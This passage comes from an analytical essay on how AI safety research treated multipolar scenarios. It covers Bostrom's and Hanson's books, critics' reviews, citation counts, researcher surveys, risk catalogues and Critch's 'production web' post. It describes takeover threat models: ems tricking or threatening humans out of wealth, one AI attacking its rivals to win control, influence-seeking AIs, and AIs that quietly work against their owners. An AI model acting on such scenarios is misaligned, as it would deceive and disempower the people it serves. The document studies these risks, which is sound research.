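Baum (2017) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, which Hanson called the first academic review. Baum considered the book by far the most detailed description of an em world and a rich baseline for future research. He welcomed its use of social science in a field dominated by physical scientists, computer scientists and philosophers. He found some of the extrapolation strained, for instance where Hanson cites an article on Amazon's data centres to support a claim about em cities.

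Baum was least convinced that humans could go on living off their investments. He thought that ems so much smarter than humans, and so interested in profit, would trick or threaten them into giving up their wealth, and that humans would likely die out or at best scrape by. He therefore criticized Hanson's suggestion that governments might subsidize a faster transition to ems as "tenuous at best and quite possibly dangerous".

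In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that some people have always been much smarter than others, yet the less smart have usually kept their wealth. He gave the example of today's retirees, who are weaker than workers in many ways but still own a great deal. He also said he had tried not to take much of a position on the overall value of the em world, since so many others were eager to discuss it, though he had already told Caplan that he rated reaching the em era well above a future without AI. He didn't explain in the reply why he had suggested subsidies.

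Caplan had made Baum's worry more precise. He assumed that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. Because ems live through millennia in one calendar year, he put the chance of a seizure within a year at about 40%. That implies about 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39%. The 0.5% is invented, and with 0.05% the result falls to 5%. But Hanson's comparison with retirees does not address the speed of em life, because an arrangement that is safe for one human lifetime may have to last through a hundred em generations in the first year.

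Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what follows the em era. Caplan asked again what was wrong with the calculation. In his reply to Baum, Hanson said that humans should probably worry more about how short the era would be and what would come next. This concession matters to AI safety researchers because even if competition among ems is harmless to us, it may lead within two years to something Hanson cannot describe.

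### Doubts about emulation

Sandberg expected much of the debate about the book to concern whether brain emulation is possible, and thought Hanson had done too little to defend it. The physicist Richard Jones did challenge the book on this point. According to Hanson's tally, Jones argued that an emulation would need a molecularly accurate model of how the brain develops and changes, because evolution did not design the brain with a separate digital layer that we could copy while ignoring the molecules underneath. Jones also doubted that social scientists know enough to predict such a society. Hanson replied that he would rather trust the experts in each field than a physicist's general scepticism.

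Estimates of how likely Hanson's scenario is differ widely. Hanson expected at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. If both numbers are exact, he gave the assumptions at most a one-in-three chance. Caplan said he could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century. Hanson later bet Matthew Barnett that ems would arrive before human-level AI of other kinds. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3% chance as of October 2024.

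None of these estimates concerns how many AIs there will be. A reader could give ems a 3% chance of coming first and a multipolar future a 70% chance, and put the book aside only because ems seemed unlikely to come first. Little attention to the book is therefore poor evidence of sidelining unless we know why people lost interest.

| Critic | What the critic mainly disputed | Danger from competition | Hanson's reply |
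|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Whether ems come first; moral verdict | At length | Moral verdict only |
| Sandberg | Too little support for the emulation premise | Briefly | Noted the complaint in his tally |
| McCluskey | When other AI arrives; wages | Hardly | Wages |
| Caplan | Growth; slavery; moral status of ems | At length | On most points |
| Jones | Emulation; social science | None in the parts Hanson quotes | General defence of experts |
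| Farrell | Social prediction; markets over hierarchy | Briefly | Forecasting method |
| Baum | Moral verdict; fate of humans | Loss of human wealth and survival | Both points |

Alexander's response is the most informative because he doubted that ems would come first and also took the intelligence explosion seriously. He was a little offended that Hanson dismissed the explosion as a comic-book plot. Both views gave him an excuse to ignore a book about competing ems, but he instead applied the book's central worry to an economy of machines that are nothing like people.

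Sandberg also argued that the economic case for radical growth seems to hold whether the copyable workers are ems or other AI, since capital could then turn almost directly into labour. He added that mainstream economists are busy with the current economy, and that nobody yet had good tools for analysing the one Hanson describes. This would help explain a shortage of follow-up research, even among people who found the book convincing.

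The reviews show that a person could reject the premise of emulation and still use the argument about competition. But we can't infer from these cases that doubts about emulation put few readers off the book, because everyone in the table cared enough to write about it, and people who thought the premise absurd would mostly have kept quiet.

### From ems to other AI workers

The book's argument about wages should also apply to copyable AI workers that are not ems, because it requires only that someone can copy a good worker for less than the worker earns. Hanson's expectation that a few excellent originals will fill most jobs should apply too, since training one worker and copying it is cheaper than training a million. His predictions about family clans, romance, peak working age and retirement rely on human psychology and would need other support for AI workers.

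Some of the details would apply only partly to other kinds of software. Alexander gave the example of a surgeon em who sleeps well once. An employer could save that rested state, start each day from it, and delete the copy when it tires. Software that never gets tired wouldn't need restarting to stay rested, but its owner might still restart it from a saved state in which it works well or has not yet learned to object.

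In June 2016, soon after the book came out, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, awarded Hanson a three-year grant to extend his work from ems to other AI. He was to study a multipolar scenario in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software. The grant, described in *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), came to $277,435 after a small addition in 2017. In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson says he had never before received support for his futurist work, including during the years he spent on *The Age of Em*.

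Open Philanthropy cited the book as a reason to expect thoughtful analysis from Hanson, though it did not agree with all of his claims or necessarily consider his new scenario the most likely. Hanson planned to use decades of experience with software to describe how firms produce it and what determines its cost, then use standard economic models to study what happens as software slowly takes over the economy. Open Philanthropy's main worry was that advanced AI might be very different from other software. Hanson invited anyone who expected AI to differ from past software to explain how, in terms that engineers or economists would recognize.

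The grant is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that multipolar scenarios were neglected. Open Philanthropy, which funds safety work, read The Age of Em, set aside the question of whether ems would come first, and paid for more work on multipolar scenarios. It thought several scenarios deserved study even though it did not know which would happen. But it was also fairly confident that nobody else planned to fund the project, and Hanson would have turned to other research without the money. A single grant to Hanson suggests that very few people were available for this work, or that very few funders wanted it.

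In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, interview notes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson complains that people concerned about AI risk engage too little with their critics. He wants them to give outside-view reasons for expecting AI soon, and he is interested in examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system. These requests are about timing and takeoff, where he thinks safety researchers are too worried, and not about the dangers of an em economy.

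## What later research cites the two books for

Citations show how researchers use a book long after the reviews have stopped. Academic Influence's profile page *Nick Bostrom* lists 611 citations for *Superintelligence* and 515 for a 2009 article on cognitive enhancement. The page gives no date or source database for these figures, so they are only a rough guide, and it has no count for *The Age of Em* because it covers only Bostrom's work.

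A better citation count wouldn't help much, since most references to *Superintelligence* may be generic. If the 611 citations each come from a different paper, and 41% are perfunctory, as in Moravcsik and Murugesan's physics sample, about 360 remain. About 36 of those would use chapter 11 if its use matched its share of the pages, but only about seven would if authors used it as rarely as they use "crisis" when citing Kuhn. It is more useful to look at what authors use the book for, and whom they credit when they write about dangers from competition.

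### Four later works

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out a research agenda on the politics of advanced AI. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) is about how policy priorities should change if superintelligence were coming. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covers 29 technical research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote a draft paper on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or many, which they call the polarity problem.

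The table counts every footnote or passage that refers to *Superintelligence*. It covers Dafoe's agenda as far as its pages on race dynamics, the opening sections of the policy paper and ARCHES, and the whole polarity draft.

| Work | References to *Superintelligence* | Cited for | Chapter 11 | *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | 9 | Misalignment and control (6), takeoff and decisive advantage (2), recommended reading (1) | Recommended | Not cited |
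| Bostrom and colleagues | 2 | Existential risk from AI | Not cited | Cited for growth rates |
| Critch and Krueger | 0 | | Not cited | Not cited |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | 3 | The leading project's head start | Not cited | Not cited |

This sample is only illustrative because it is tiny, Dafoe worked on two of the four texts, and he and Bostrom belonged to the same institute. Of the 14 references, eight concern control or AI risk in general, five concern takeoff and the race between projects, and one recommends chapters to read and is the only one to mention chapter 11. If each reference had a 10% chance of involving the chapter, we would expect 1.4 such references, with a 58% chance of finding one or none. The count is therefore no evidence of neglect, and the individual cases are more informative.

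### Dafoe's reading list

Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He distinguishes AI safety, which deals with how to build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions that build and use it. He recommends *Superintelligence* to readers who want an overview of governance, especially chapter 4 on the speed of takeoff, chapter 5 on whether one project could gain a decisive advantage, chapter 11 on multipolar scenarios and chapter 14 on strategy.

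None of the four control chapters is on this list. Dafoe cites the book six times on misalignment and control, mostly in his summary of AI safety, so he had no objection to those chapters. He picked the ones that suited his field, much as education researchers and cognitive scientists cited different parts of *How People Learn*. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt to date to introduce researchers to the field. GovAI was praising its own director's work, but newcomers who turned to the agenda would have found chapter 11 among the first things to read.

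In the pages covered here, Dafoe never cites the chapter for a particular argument, even where he discusses the same subject. He lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, the fourth being "systematic value erosion from competition". Competitors repeatedly have to choose between pursuing what they ultimately value and adapting to keep their wealth and power. For instance, a firm that wants its digital workers to have pleasant lives may have to give this up to match a rival's prices. If everyone who refuses to adapt falls behind, those values gradually disappear, even though nobody wanted them to.

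This is close to the worry in the second part of chapter 11, but Dafoe cites neither Bostrom nor Hanson for it. He only thanks a colleague, Daniel Dewey, for suggesting the wording. The passage would look like reinvention if Dafoe didn't recommend chapter 11 six pages later.

Dafoe cites economists on wages. His sources on inequality and labour's share of income include a 2017 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. He expects human-level AI to make that share ever smaller, which would increase inequality because capital is much more unequally distributed than the ability to work. He also warns that countries might compete to attract capital by lowering taxes and cutting welfare, which would make it hard for each to support its own unemployed. In Bostrom's chapter, people without investments depend on charity or redistribution, and this competition is one reason they might not get the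 redistribution.

Dafoe also makes an early version of the neglect charge. He writes that most initial thinking about AI safety concerned accidents from one deliberately designed system. He contrasts this with "AI systemic risks", which arise from many competing and cooperating agents, and calls that framing "relatively neglected". His example is AI that upsets the nuclear balance faster than states can adjust, even if no system malfunctions and nobody misuses one. One of his sources is a 2018 report co-written by Edward Geist, who had complained in his review of *Superintelligence* that the book offered little help with this kind of problem.

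The agenda takes up the dispute over takeoff more directly. Dafoe cites Yudkowsky, MIRI and chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* for the view that progress could be rapid and general, and Hanson, Christiano, Grace and Goertzel, among others, against the idea that such progress would happen in one place. His sources for Hanson and Goertzel are the July 2014 blog review and the long response to Bostrom. The agenda therefore includes Hanson's argument that there will be many AIs, but not his 400-odd pages on what such a world might be like. Reviewers of *Superintelligence* had also taken up the objection that there would be many AIs more than the danger such a world might pose.

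### Bostrom's own citations

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn begin their policy paper by assuming that cheap, generally intelligent machines can replace nearly all human labour. They cite *Superintelligence* for the closely related claims that the transition would pose existential risks and that the risk of destruction by AI is not very small. These citations are generic, and Bostrom wrote the book himself.

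The paper then discusses failures of global coordination. Developers racing to be first might cut back on safety. In a "hyper-competitive global economy", countries that protect digital workers from exploitation might lose business to countries that don't. Evolutionary dynamics might push development in bad directions that are unavoidable without effective worldwide coordination. The last two concerns are central to chapter 11. The paper cites Bostrom (2004) and Alexander (2014) for the evolutionary concern, but nothing for the exploitation of digital workers. The 2004 work is evidently "The future of human evolution", the essay Sandberg thought of when he reviewed *The Age of Em*.

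Bostrom and colleagues clearly didn't overlook chapter 11 or consider it irrelevant. They may have preferred the essay because it was the original source or treats the subject at greater length. An author who knows the chapter well can therefore write about a danger it describes without citing it.

They suggest improving existing institutions for global cooperation. They also consider favouring paths of development that would give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world in an emergency. Like the readers who argued over citizen units, they see a single dominant power as a possible remedy for competition. A paper that discusses such a power may therefore be responding to multipolar dangers, and a search that sorted papers by whether they mention one AI or many could easily misclassify it.

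The paper cites *The Age of Em* once, pointing to chapter 16 for the claim that growth rates might rise by several orders of magnitude. Hanson's own baseline is a rise of about 180 times, or slightly more than two orders of magnitude. The acknowledgments include Hanson among the people thanked for comments. A reader of the paper would come across *The Age of Em* as a source on economic growth and would not learn that it describes a world of competing minds in detail.

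### ARCHES

Critch and Krueger classify technical research by how many parties delegate a task and how many AI systems they delegate it to. In "single/single" delegation, one person or group relies on one system. In "multi/multi" delegation, several parties with different interests rely on several systems. They question in one section whether single/single delegation is an adequate picture of the problem, and explain in another how to move from there to the multi/multi case. The 29 research directions are spread as follows.

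| Who delegates | To one AI system | To several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 12 | 8 |
| Several parties | 5 | 4 |

Twelve directions (41%) involve several AI systems, a large share for a field said to study only one. But in eight of the twelve, a single party directs all the systems, as when a company runs a fleet of robots. This raises coordination problems but no contest over who controls the world. Only the last four directions involve both several parties and several AIs, as a multipolar scenario requires. They make up 14% of the directions and fill eight (12%) of the 66 pages from the start of the single/single section to the further reading. By comparison, Chapter 11 takes up 10% of the pages of *Superintelligence*.

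Critch and Krueger set out to go beyond the single-AI case, but they gave the competitive case about the same share of space as Bostrom did. One likely reason is that they illustrate each direction with existing work that researchers could build on, so they had more to write about subjects where more work existed. The share of space doesn't reflect which directions they think matter most, since they explicitly decline to rank them.

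They also complain of neglect, but what they find neglected is existential risk as a whole. In June 2020, they wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of discussed the existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Their comparison includes five earlier agendas, one of them *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from 2016. They suggest four causes:

- Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that it is a hard goal for any one researcher to pursue.
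- Computer scientists were not used to writing about the possible harms of their work.
- Most relevant research also helps with smaller problems, and authors find those easier to explain.
- Science fiction had made the subject embarrassing for some academics.

The four do not include a fixation on one dominant AI, though Critch gave it a large role in his 2021 forum post. If the technical agendas avoided existential risk altogether, they would have had little reason to cite either chapter 11 or Bostrom's account of how a misaligned superintelligence could destroy humanity.

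In the opening pages of ARCHES, where a generic citation of *Superintelligence* would have been natural, Critch and Krueger cite two of Bostrom's papers instead, one from 1998 for the concept of superintelligence and one from 2013 for existential risk. They evidently knew his work, so this choice reflects their citation habits and isn't evidence of their view of chapter 11. The contents list also includes some of that chapter's themes, such as unsafe development races and the economic displacement of humans, which appear under "hazardous social conditions".

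### The polarity problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closest to the classic question, asking how likely a single superintelligence is to end up in control if at least one AI pursues power strategically, and whether humanity should want that outcome. They tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main argument is a thought experiment in which one AI in ten shares human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will share our values. They think that such a minority would probably protect us, and that humans might have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in world politics. They concede that a long war among the AIs could kill humans as bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough,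 it might be safer to gamble on a single AI.

A population of AIs helps most if their values are independent. If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88% (1 − 0.9^20). But if all 20 developers use the same methods and make the same mistake, the chance may remain close to 10%.

Bostrom's chapter suggests another objection, that a friendly minority may not last. Suppose the aligned AIs start with 10% of all resources and spend enough on human welfare that their resources grow by 9% a year, while the others' grow by 10%. After a century, the aligned share is about 4%. A good reply is that an AI that cares about humanity's long-term future could invest as large a share of its resources as its rivals do now, and spend the proceeds on humans later. Competition would then work against AIs that spend early, whether or not they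 are friendly. The reply fails if protecting humans takes a lot of resources from the start. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't discuss this problem, and the only multipolar danger they describe in any detail is conflict. They don't mention falling wages, population growth or the loss of consciousness.

Most of the draft is about how likely each outcome is. In the basic model, the first AI attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival tries to put up a defence before then. Both need the same takeoff time *TT* before they can act. The attack then takes time *AT*, the defence takes *DT*, and the rival starts later by a lag *LT*. The first AI wins if

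*TT* + *AT* < *LT* + *TT* + *DT*.

*TT* appears on both sides, so the condition reduces to *AT* < *LT* + *DT*. The length of takeoff makes no difference if it is the same for both AIs.

In one example, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. The rival is therefore usually ready after 18 units, well before the attack, and the probability of a single winner is about 0.3%. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single winner is almost certain.

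Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that the real values favour the attacker. They draw on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side has the money to find only one. The defender then has a one in ten chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found. A defender with enough money to find nearly all the flaws does much better. The two therefore think the more dangerous outcome may also be the more likely one, and they look for ways to change this.

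Some of their proposals follow from more complicated versions of the model, in which the AIs weigh costs and probabilities before acting. If an AI doesn't know whether it is ahead, it has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing an attack. Adding more AIs has a similar effect, since an attacker must then defeat every one of them. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't simply recommend more AI projects, because more projects would also make it harder for humanity to agree never to build such systems, or to detect and disable dangerous ones.

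Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite *Superintelligence* three times, with page numbers, always on the leading project's head start. In one passage they disagree with Bostrom. He imagines two projects six months apart, each of which needs nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes after 12 months, while its rival reaches the crossover point only after 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader would benefit from a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up. In their basic model, the shape of takeoff doesn't matter, because an attack's success depends only on timing and not on how capable the two sides are. They acknowledge that this would change if greater capability made an attack more likely to succeed.

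The engagement with *Superintelligence* is careful, but it doesn't extend to the third part of chapter 11, where Bostrom discusses how a multipolar world might still become a singleton. The model assumes that the first encounter between two AIs decides the outcome. If the world can still unify later, the model could be right that several AIs survive the first encounter but wrong about who ends up in control. The draft does mention repeated encounters as a subject for future work.

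Bostrom's discussion of treaties is even more relevant. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the political scientist James Fearon's account of war to explain why AIs might fight when both sides could gain from a deal. On this account, rational opponents may fail to agree if they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold between AIs. For example, a weaker AI would gain nothing by making concessions if the stronger one could still attack afterwards. If artificial minds could commit themselves more credibly than humans, as Bostrom suggests, lack of trust would be less of an obstacle.

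Two philosophers who had a copy of *Superintelligence* wrote about multipolar outcomes without using its "Multipolar scenarios" chapter, although parts of it bear directly on their assumptions. Of the four works, theirs is the best candidate for sidelining. But they had posted the draft to get feedback and asked for pointers to related work they had missed, so they may have left the chapter out only because the paper was unfinished.

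### Whom they credit instead

The next table lists subjects from chapter 11 that these works discuss without citing it.

| Subject | Work | Source credited |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's falling share of income | Dafoe | Economists |
| Loss of values through competition | Dafoe | None, but thanks to a colleague for the wording |
| Harmful evolutionary dynamics | Bostrom and colleagues | Bostrom's 2004 essay and Alexander |
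| Exploitation of digital workers | Bostrom and colleagues | None |
| Agreements between AIs | Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Fearon |

Four of the five missing citations are in work by Bostrom, who wrote the chapter, or Dafoe, who recommended it. We would expect sidelining to come from authors who didn't know the chapter or thought it irrelevant, so these four omissions probably reflect ordinary citation habits instead. When Dafoe writes about decisive strategic advantage or the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, he cites *Superintelligence*, which made these ideas widely known. When he writes about wages or war, he draws on the large literature in economics and political science.

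The same habit would make authors trained in game theory or economics less likely to cite chapter 11, since they already know many of the ideas behind it and have little need of a philosopher's summary to reach the same conclusion about AI. The explanation is weaker for the prospect that competition will favour minds without consciousness, because few specialists study it. An author who described that danger from scratch, without referring to Bostrom, Hanson or Alexander, would be better evidence that the classic material had been forgotten, but none of the five cases fits that description.

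These authors may also have cited Bostrom mostly on control because they think control matters in any kind of world, since even one AI among many has to do what its owner wants. On this view, competition mainly raises the standard that control methods must meet, because an owner whose obedient AI is much weaker than a reckless rival's will be tempted to abandon it. The opposing view is that obedient AIs can still draw their owners into an arms race that no owner wants, just as well-meaning governments can, so the solution has to include institutions. Some work on control may also become less urgent if no AI can quickly gain a decisive lead, because developers could then test many systems and discard the bad ones.

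Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the first view in their thought experiment. They judge a multipolar world mainly by how many of its AIs are aligned, as though it were the single-AI problem repeated many times. This is a mild form of restatement, and they partly correct for it by allowing that wars could break out even when many of the AIs are on our side.

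## How much attention multipolar dangers received in surveys, risk catalogues and forum posts

To tell whether multipolar concerns were outnumbered, we need figures on how many people thought these dangers likely and how many wrote about them. The two figures can differ a lot. A researcher may think competition between AIs is the most likely route to disaster and still work only on controlling a single model, because that's where the jobs are or what she was trained to do.

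### What researchers thought likely

The best evidence of what researchers believed comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organizations, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Bostrom's institute, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or some other one, had been the cause. Two of the five came from *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 forum post by Christiano.

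| Scenario | What goes wrong | AIs involved |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | An AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | One |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 | AIs that training has accidentally made influence-seeking fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Several |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence | Several |
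| War | Developments in AI cause or worsen a war between humans | Not specified |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | Not specified |

The median answers for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the means between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. On average, these researchers gave the single dominant AI less than a fifth of the probability. They also disagreed a good deal. The middle half of the answers for that scenario ranged from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

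So by 2020 the field did not generally believe that one dominant AI was the only thing to fear. But the survey didn't measure how many respondents feared what chapter 11 describes, because none of its five scenarios concerns falling wages, runaway copying or the loss of consciousness to competition. Part 2 of Christiano's post involves many AIs, but in the survey's wording the danger comes from each of them seeking influence, which is a control problem repeated across many systems. Anyone who worried about Bostrom's Malthusian economy would have had to put it under "other".

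Clarke and his colleagues picked these five because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions. They add that almost all the scenarios except "Superintelligence" had become salient only in the previous four years or so, since about 2017. *Superintelligence* and *The Age of Em* were both out by then, but evidently had not made a world of many AIs salient to the people Clarke had in mind.

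Clarke and colleagues named the scenario of a takeover by one AI after Bostrom's book. In a footnote, they concede that this was probably a mistake and point out that the book describes many scenarios, but they think the takeover is the one most people remember from it. This fits Small's account of concept symbols. Their claim about what people remember is an impression rather than a measurement, though the three had better reason than most to know how the field talked.

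About 50 of the 75 respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for the single-AI scenario since their first year in the field.

By the test for argued rejection, any respondents who had changed their minds and had earlier dismissed chapter 11 because they expected a singleton should have gone back to it. The survey's write-up warns that some respondents may only have learned of other scenarios that could happen first, without coming to doubt a fast takeoff. Still, the people who had changed their minds were a large potential audience for the chapter.

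The survey has another weakness besides its 56% response rate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy noticed that its definition of a catastrophe due to AI technically covered a nuclear war that happened because nobody had yet built an AI able to prevent it. The organizers agreed they should have clarified this, but doubted it had affected many answers.

### Risk catalogues and government documents

Catalogues of AI risks provide a comparison with people outside the safety community. The largest is a database at MIT. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes it as holding more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. Three of these matter here:

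- "Competitive dynamics" covers companies or states that race to build and deploy AI and so release unsafe systems.
- "Multi-agent risks" covers conflict and collusion between AIs, cascading failures and selection pressures.
- "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is close to the control problem.

The first edition, from August 2024, covered 43 frameworks. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports that 12% of them, or about five, mentioned competitive dynamics. Those five may have little to do with chapter 11, because the definition of competitive dynamics describes the race to build advanced AI, not the world that follows it. That edition had 23 subdomains. The current list has 24, and the last one, multi-agent risks, appears to be the addition.

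The frameworks come from a wide range of authors. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine added that December, including a British government paper, a MITRE report on chatbots and a study of risks from robots. One of the nine classifies failures of generative AI using 499 reported incidents, so it can't include an economy of competing digital minds, which has never existed. At least two of the others could cover the subject. A 2025 framework by Chin uses "polarity" as one of seven attributes for describing any catastrophic risk, and a research agenda by Anwar and others includes safety failures among multiple agents.

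Government documents rarely discuss it. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced a project that mapped more than 1,000 documents on AI governance, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate how well each one covers each subdomain. These were the extremes:

| Most often covered | Least often covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
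| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Three of the five least covered subjects are themes of chapter 11: the treatment of digital workers, the risks from AIs interacting with one another (multi-agent risks), and what happens to people whose work has lost its value. AI pursuing its own goals is among neither the most nor the least covered subjects, so it got more coverage than multi-agent risks. But power centralization, which is closer to fears of a singleton, is also among the least covered.

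The picture of a lone superintelligent maximizer probably doesn't explain this pattern, because the officials who wrote these documents were mostly concerned with hacking and privacy, and few of them are likely to have had a view on takeoff. Multipolar dangers can evidently go unmentioned for more ordinary reasons, such as being speculative and having no agency in charge of them. Only the broad pattern is reliable, since the documents are mostly American and in English, and the model tended to overestimate their coverage.

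### Posts under LessWrong's tag

LessWrong has a tag for posts on multipolar scenarios, with a short definition by Raemon and Dakara. In May 2026 the tag listed 27 posts.

| Year of post | Tagged posts |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 |
| 2016–2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 6 |
| 2025 | 4 |

The tag is too patchy to show whether the subject disappeared for four years and then revived. Readers apply tags by hand, often long after a post appears. The only tagged post from 2015 is Grace's for the first week on chapter 11, "Multipolar scenarios", and nobody tagged the reading group's posts for the other two weeks. *What Failure Looks Like* is also missing, although a 2020 summary of the discussion about it is on the list. With these gaps, we can't use the tag to estimate what share of the forum's writing dealt with the subject.

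The list is more useful for seeing what kind of post did well. The median post has 20 points, and only three have more than 100. Two of those three seem from their titles to cover wider subjects, one AI agents built from language models and the other AI risk in general. The third, by Critch, has 287 points and 65 comments. If the community tended to dismiss multipolar dangers, its response to this post should show it.

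### Critch's production web

In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of human extinction in which no single person or AI is to blame. In the main one, software companies sell a tool that can manage a firm better than its managers, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Eventually, they can together mine, build and manufacture without human suppliers. Critch calls this network the production web.

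People are delighted at first, because goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and it's hard to sue a company for harm when its products are almost free. By the time everyone realizes that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms for food and power, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

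Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports, so the automated firms move to countries with looser rules, and the strict countries relax their rules or go into decline. He argues that competitive pressure drives the outcome, whoever carries out each step, so fixing one company or one AI may achieve nothing. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.

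Plenty of computer scientists study systems of many interacting agents, and plenty of people think technically about extinction from AI, but Critch also complained that the two groups hardly overlapped. Attention to such processes came mostly from the humanities and social sciences.

The post's list of earlier successes in thinking this way includes Alexander's "ascended economy" and his essay on Moloch, Dafoe's work, a book by Yudkowsky and several papers on races between AI developers, but neither *Superintelligence* nor *The Age of Em*. Critch introduces "multipolar" as futurology jargon without saying where the term comes from. In the comments, readers suggested other predecessors, including two works by Kaj Sotala, a post by Grace and a 1955 Philip K. Dick story about self-running factories. Critch, who had never read the story, added it to the post.

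Critch's post, the most successful under a tag that credits Bostrom's book, therefore developed an idea close to one in the book but traced it to other people. This is closer to reinvention without citation than anything in the research papers. But the idea may have become common property, since Critch credits Alexander, who discussed much the same worry in his review of Hanson. Either way, readers got the argument without the classic texts. By mid-2026, more than 100 posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Critch's post (counting cross-posts twice), while Grace's post on the first part of chapter 11 had been linked six times, including in comments.

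### Did critics dismiss it?

The critics argued with it at length. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected that the firms in the story cause harm because their AIs are misaligned in the ordinary sense of not doing what their owners want. She accepted that AIs serving different users might end up in conflicts that leave them all worse off, but argued that if each AI really served its user, people could ask those AIs to design better ways of cooperating.

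Christiano pressed the same point by asking what happens inside one of these firms. He argued that an AI chief executive that wanted to benefit the shareholders would automate, trade and reinvest like its competitors, and end up just as rich. He asked when it would stop handing over the proceeds, and why, if food and oxygen were running out, it wouldn't warn the board or put its resources into securing them.

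Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that even a 99.99% aligned AI may not be safe, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its AI to correct its course, then tells it to carry on without the meetings because they slow the firm down. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but any board that stopped alone would make its firm slower than the rest. On this view, the failure is the lack of an agreement between the boards.

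Christiano considered an AI that keeps its owner content from day to day while its actions gradually lead to the owner's death a clear case of misalignment, which alignment research exists to prevent. The dispute was partly about words, and one commenter thought the difference between Critch's story and a similar one by Christiano was merely semantic. But it has practical consequences, because Critch wanted more researchers to study bargaining between companies and countries, while Christiano thought making each AI trustworthy was the easier way to prevent the disaster.

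They also disagreed about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep human values in a competitive world. Christiano thought the disadvantage is very small. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, while someone who cares about people reinvests 95% and uses the rest to keep humans safe and comfortable. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, the second owner's share has fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller. The second owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so they keep 69% of their original share. An owner who starts with a tenth of the world would still have about 7% of a world 10,000 times richer.

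Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when small advantages decide who copies whom. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, but one of them develops a business culture that cares only about output. That country pulls ahead, and the other lets a similar culture develop to keep up. Because these cultures have simple goals, they can cooperate more easily than the countries can.

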